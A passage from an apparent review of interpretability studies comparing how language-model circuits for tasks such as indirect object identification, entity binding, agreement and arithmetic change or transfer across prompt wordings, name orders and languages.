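In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear grouping by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, they tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was unclear and several groups contained a mix of name orders and wordings.

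Prompts with the same order and wording still differ in their names, places and objects, so the groups appear only because order or wording changes the circuit more than those details do. But different groups don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two wordings, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" it. The circuits were highly similar, with most heads receiving matching signals. One difference was that the model used head 4.5 an extra time on the second prompt, to distinguish between its two uses of the word "to". The method's attention threshold also falls as the prompt gets longer, so it treats wordings of different lengths slightly differently. That might add to the grouping in Pythia, though it evidently didn't produce one in GPT-2 small.

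### The same mover head with different signals

Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small, looking at the signals arriving at every head, to find out what separates the groups. Some heads, such as induction head 5.9, received nearly the same signals in both circuits. In other cases, different heads served the same function. For example, head 3.2 in the BABA circuit received much the same signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit.

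Mover head 9.9 copies the right name in both circuits but receives different signals in each. The signals that reach it at the end of the prompt have a negative cosine similarity between the two circuits, so they point in partly opposite directions. The signals at the names it attends to have a similarity near zero.

The typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The right answer, "Kelly", is the second of the two names. Four heads tag "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because these signals match. In the ABBA prompt, the right answer is the first name, so that tag would pick out the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead relies on broader cues about sentence structure, such as whether a word completes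 a sequence or belongs to a repeated pattern. Signals that mark a word as a proper noun help in both cases.

These descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. A language model wrote them after reading the text in which each signal was strongest. For the signal described as "second item", that text included program code where *y* follows *x*. In a larger test, a second language model judged that such descriptions fitted the strongest examples better than random examples for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

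An older experiment supports the difference in signals independently of those descriptions. Wang and colleagues swapped the opening names in a copy of the prompt, then patched the inhibition heads' outputs from that copy into the original. The repeated name was the same in both, so only the information about its position was wrong. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. When they instead kept the position and changed the name to a random one, the logit difference was still 2.45. An inhibition signal from one name order therefore steers the mover heads toward the wrong name in the other.

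But a single mechanism that records where the repeated name first appeared would probably produce this too. The recorded position would be first in BABA prompts and second in ABBA prompts, and the mover heads would avoid that position. Opposite values of one variable could well produce a negative cosine similarity. A simple reversal does not explain why the signals at the names are unrelated, or why four heads tag the second name only in the BABA circuit. So the two orders probably differ in more than one value, but the comparison of signals doesn't establish that GPT-2 small has two separate algorithms.

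### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, covering both name orders and four wordings. In mGPT, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads and MLP layers were active in every language, as earlier work on translated IOI prompts had found. The signals were only partly shared, and the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components throughout, but its circuits grouped by language, not by name order.

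More closely related languages had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the average circuit distance between two languages correlated with measures of how much their syntax differs (0.83) and how distantly they are related (0.88). The figures for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages make only six pairs, and three of those pair English with a Romance language, so a gap between English and the other three could account for much of the correlation. The team also chose names natural to each language, so some of the "language-specific" signals may reflect the names. Franco and colleagues describe the multilingual result as suggestive.

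### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams disagree partly because they changed different things in the prompts. Nainani and colleagues repeated the right answer, while Franco and colleagues changed the name order and the wording. Nainani and colleagues also noticed that name order matters for head 2.2, a previous token head, but their main comparison concerns repetition. Neither result can be inferred from the other, because a model could handle an extra "Mary" with its usual circuit and still treat the two name orders differently.

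The larger part of the difference comes from what each study compared. Nainani and colleagues compared components and edges, while Franco and colleagues compared signals. In Franco and colleagues' own circuits, signals separated the groups best, followed by edges and then lists of components. Two lists of components match on head 9.9 if both include it, even if the head reads different signals in each circuit. The original IOI circuit also came from averaging over prompts in both orders, so it could not have revealed a difference between the two orders.

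The two studies are therefore compatible. GPT-2 small largely reuses its IOI components when the prompt changes, but some of those components receive different signals. It is still unclear whether the different signals amount to different computations, and Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test this by running the circuit from one kind of prompt on another. Such a test can detect a real difference, as Bayat Makou and colleagues showed with small models trained on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other recalling a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

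## Circuits found on one version of a task and tested on another

Franco and colleagues did not test whether the IOI circuit for one name order works on the other, but Rai and colleagues did, in GPT-2 small. The circuit they found on BABA prompts scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the 0.59 of the circuit found on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit, however, clearly failed on BABA prompts, scoring 0.52 where the BABA circuit scored 0.85.

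### Four tasks in 32 variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name the object in one of them. Some variants change the difficulty, for example by varying the number of boxes. Others change the sentence structure or the subject matter, for example by replacing the names in IOI with letters. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts. The models were GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

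Transfer fails when a circuit falls short of the variant's own circuit by more than an allowance for noise. To set the allowance, the team drew two bootstrap samples of a variant's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The allowance is the gap that 95% of these repetitions stayed within. Its median was 0.056, and the highest value was 0.219. The team compared only variants that differ in one respect, and only in models that do the task reasonably well, which left 136 pairs:

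| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But three quarters of the pairs are from entity binding, and many of these reuse the same few circuits, so the totals mostly reflect that one task. Sequence completion circuits always transferred, and the two addition pairs that transferred only one way fell short in the other direction by 0.03 or less.

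### One-way transfer

In Qwen2.5-7B, on lists of eight boxes, the circuit found on questions about the eighth box transferred to questions about the first box, but the first-box circuit transferred poorly to eighth-box questions. On eighth-box questions, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit scored 0.27. On first-box questions, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 and the first-box circuit scored 0.80.

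Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for such results. One mechanism may include the other, so that the eighth-box circuit contains everything the model needs for the first box and more. Or the model may use two different mechanisms that share some parts. All the circuits here have about the same number of edges, so the results are not due to a difference in circuit size, which Hanna and colleagues blamed for the uneven transfer between their category and capitals circuits.

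The scoring rule also contributes to apparent one-way transfer, because a circuit fails only if it scores too low. By the usual standard, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, so it passes despite having nearly double the full model's effect. The circuit found on lists of two fails on lists of eight (0.68 against 1.06). This pair therefore counts as one-way transfer, although neither circuit describes the model well on the other list length.

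The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, the IOI circuits for names and for letters failed on each other's prompts. A typical letter prompt introduces "Person X and Person Y" and ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person". It differs from the name prompts in more than subject matter, because its last word has already occurred three times, each time followed by one of the two candidate answers. Heads that continue repeated sequences might therefore give the model some help. Of the other four failures, one is another IOI pair in Llama and three involve questions about the eighth box.

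Three of the seven pairs fail narrowly, with the smaller of the two shortfalls exceeding the allowance by 0.02 or less. The allowance also covers only the choice of test prompts, though a circuit found on a fresh sample of the *same* variant might score differently too.

Edge overlap poorly predicts which pairs transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts overlap by 0.58. In Llama, the circuits for addition prompts like "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" overlap by only 0.35, less than most pairs that fail both ways. Yet the first circuit scored 1.00 on the second kind of prompt, compared with 0.97 for the circuit found on that kind. The second circuit scored 0.90 on the first kind, compared with 0.93 for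 the circuit found on it.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Researchers often pool many templates before they search for a circuit, in the hope that the result will be more general. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the pooled prompts call for different mechanisms. They mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts, found one circuit for the mixture, and tested it on each task separately. With addition and entity binding in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

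| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does about as well as or better than each one on that circuit's own task. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a budget of 5% leaves plenty of room to combine the two circuits.

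An uneven mixture can also work. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of 30% IOI and 70% sequence completion prompts did 88% as well on IOI as a dedicated circuit. The effect also depends on the search method. With the simpler EAP method, the circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search mostly found a circuit for addition. For most of the other mixtures, both methods gave the same pattern.

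A high score on a varied set of prompts therefore shows that a circuit covers those prompts, but not that the model handles them all in the same way. Pooling templates can hide the differences that a test of generality should find. The experiment is an extreme case because addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks. Variants of a single task probably share more of their mechanism, but that also makes it harder to notice when a circuit combines different mechanisms.

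### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
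4. Find one circuit for each group.

On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task in all three models, although the algorithm had no task labels. In the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transfer in neither direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly specialized, with different circuits scoring well on different variants. Random groups of the same size produced some specialization in two pairs.

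The method did not consistently outperform random grouping on the remaining pairs. The team also had to specify the number of groups within a task, because the method's automatic rule typically produced ten groups when there were only two or three variants.

A clean split between groups doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms for them. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuits for the two variants are interchangeable, with both scoring 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The groups are best treated as guesses to check with a transfer test, which is how the team describes them.

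### Does rewording change the circuit?

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, where the model must follow a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The circuits formed two groups according to the prompt's template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

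They also describe a failed transfer between two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". With the circuit from the first prompt, the model preferred the wrong verb form on the second, although the full model got it right. The circuit from the second prompt did much better on the first, with a preference of 0.26 for the right form, compared with 0.35 for the full model. This is another case of one-way transfer, but one chosen pair is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

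Wu and colleagues tested whether a model would reuse one circuit if training forced most of its weights to zero, which is known to produce smaller circuits. On a Python task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31–0.34 in the models with only sparse weights, compared with 0.37–0.38 in ordinary models. Circuits for different templates overlapped somewhat more in the sparsest models than in the less sparse ones, but circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the increase may not reflect a more unified method.

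A second study of agreement found better generalization. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduced the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. They built it using only sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", then tested it on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, simple sentences and examples from Wikipedia. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb on the original type of sentence and 67–86% on the others. Swapping in activations from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way toward the other verb form on the original type and 78–89% on the others.

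However, the circuit failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb to the end of the template, and activations from simple sentences had little effect on other kinds of sentence. They also acknowledge that the circuit omits another head that carries some of the same information, and that they chose the circuit's parts partly by hand.

Rewording an instruction seems to matter less than changing a sentence's structure. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters that grade texts, for example by rating how similar two sentences are. Circuits found with a paraphrased instruction overlapped the original circuits about as much as circuits found on two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt noticeably reduced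 the overlap.

The answer format affected which attention heads were in the circuit. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to judge whether sentences were grammatical, either with a rating from 1 to 5 or with a category label. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the labelling circuit. The shared heads suggest that the model uses a common step to judge the sentence, then separate steps to turn that judgment into a rating or a label.

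### Why the results on wording differ

| Study | Models | Change to the prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Sentence structure or wording | Overlap of circuits found on single prompts |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Sentence structure | Effect of one fixed circuit on new prompts |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Five models, 7–27B | Wording of the instruction | Overlap of circuits found on many prompts |

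The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count as a new template. In some of Wu and colleagues' sentences, such as "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with the last word. In others, such as "The keys to the cabinet", it must agree with an earlier one. Only the second kind requires an attention head to carry the subject's number forward, and this difference alone could produce two groups of circuits with few edges in common. In the Pythia-1B study, all the constructed sentences except the simple ones place another noun between the subject and the verb, so they all require this step. Paraphrasing an instruction changes even less. This fits the results from Rai and colleagues, whose circuits for three phrasings of the same addition question overlapped by 0.51–0.56 and transferred almost perfectly.

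Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits for IOI, where the templates differ mainly in wording and name order, so sentence structure does not fully explain the dependence. This evidence is weaker because the IOI circuits missed the team's faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of those in GPT-2 small.

The measures also differ. A circuit found on a single prompt may include edges that matter only for that prompt's words, whereas averaging over hundreds of prompts removes many of these. Overlap and transfer can also lead to different conclusions, as the addition circuits show. Yao and colleagues left the rest of the model running in their tests, so although their results show that the same few parts strongly affect agreement in many sentences, the model could have both this shared core and additional edges specific to particular templates.

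Model size may also matter, but none of these studies isolates its effect. That would require running the same templates and test on models of several sizes.

### Shared circuits and correct answers

Most of these experiments use prompts that the model already answers well, but two studies of arithmetic test whether accuracy falls when the circuit changes. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) sorted addition problems by the number of digits in each operand and found that Gemma-2 2B's edge scores formed about five groups. Accuracy also varied between the groups. In some cases, putting the longer number second instead of first changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

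de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared problems written in digits ("44 + 22 =") with the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. They used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems and 13 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each format they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The scores measured how strongly each neuron supported the model's own answer over its answer to the same problem with plus and minus signs exchanged. This avoids the need for right answers, which would be a poor guide to what the model is doing in a format where it is usually wrong.

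| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is far above chance. The drop in accuracy is much larger than Rai and colleagues' results with modestly reworded addition questions would suggest, but their questions kept the numbers as digits. Writing the numbers as words seems to be the harder change.

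With only 13 models, the correlations are uncertain, and the Italian one is not statistically significant. A larger or better-trained model might also have both higher accuracy and more overlap without one causing the other. Comparing problems within a single model avoids this difficulty. In English, 12 of the 13 models were significantly more likely to answer a problem correctly when they relied more on the digit circuit.

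When a problem written in words hardly engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. When the problem engaged the circuit strongly, a right answer was more likely but far from certain, because the model could still go wrong elsewhere. The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler practical predictor of correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues found that in English this uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did (11.9% against 11.0%). It explained considerably more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). The circuit still added some information in all three languages.
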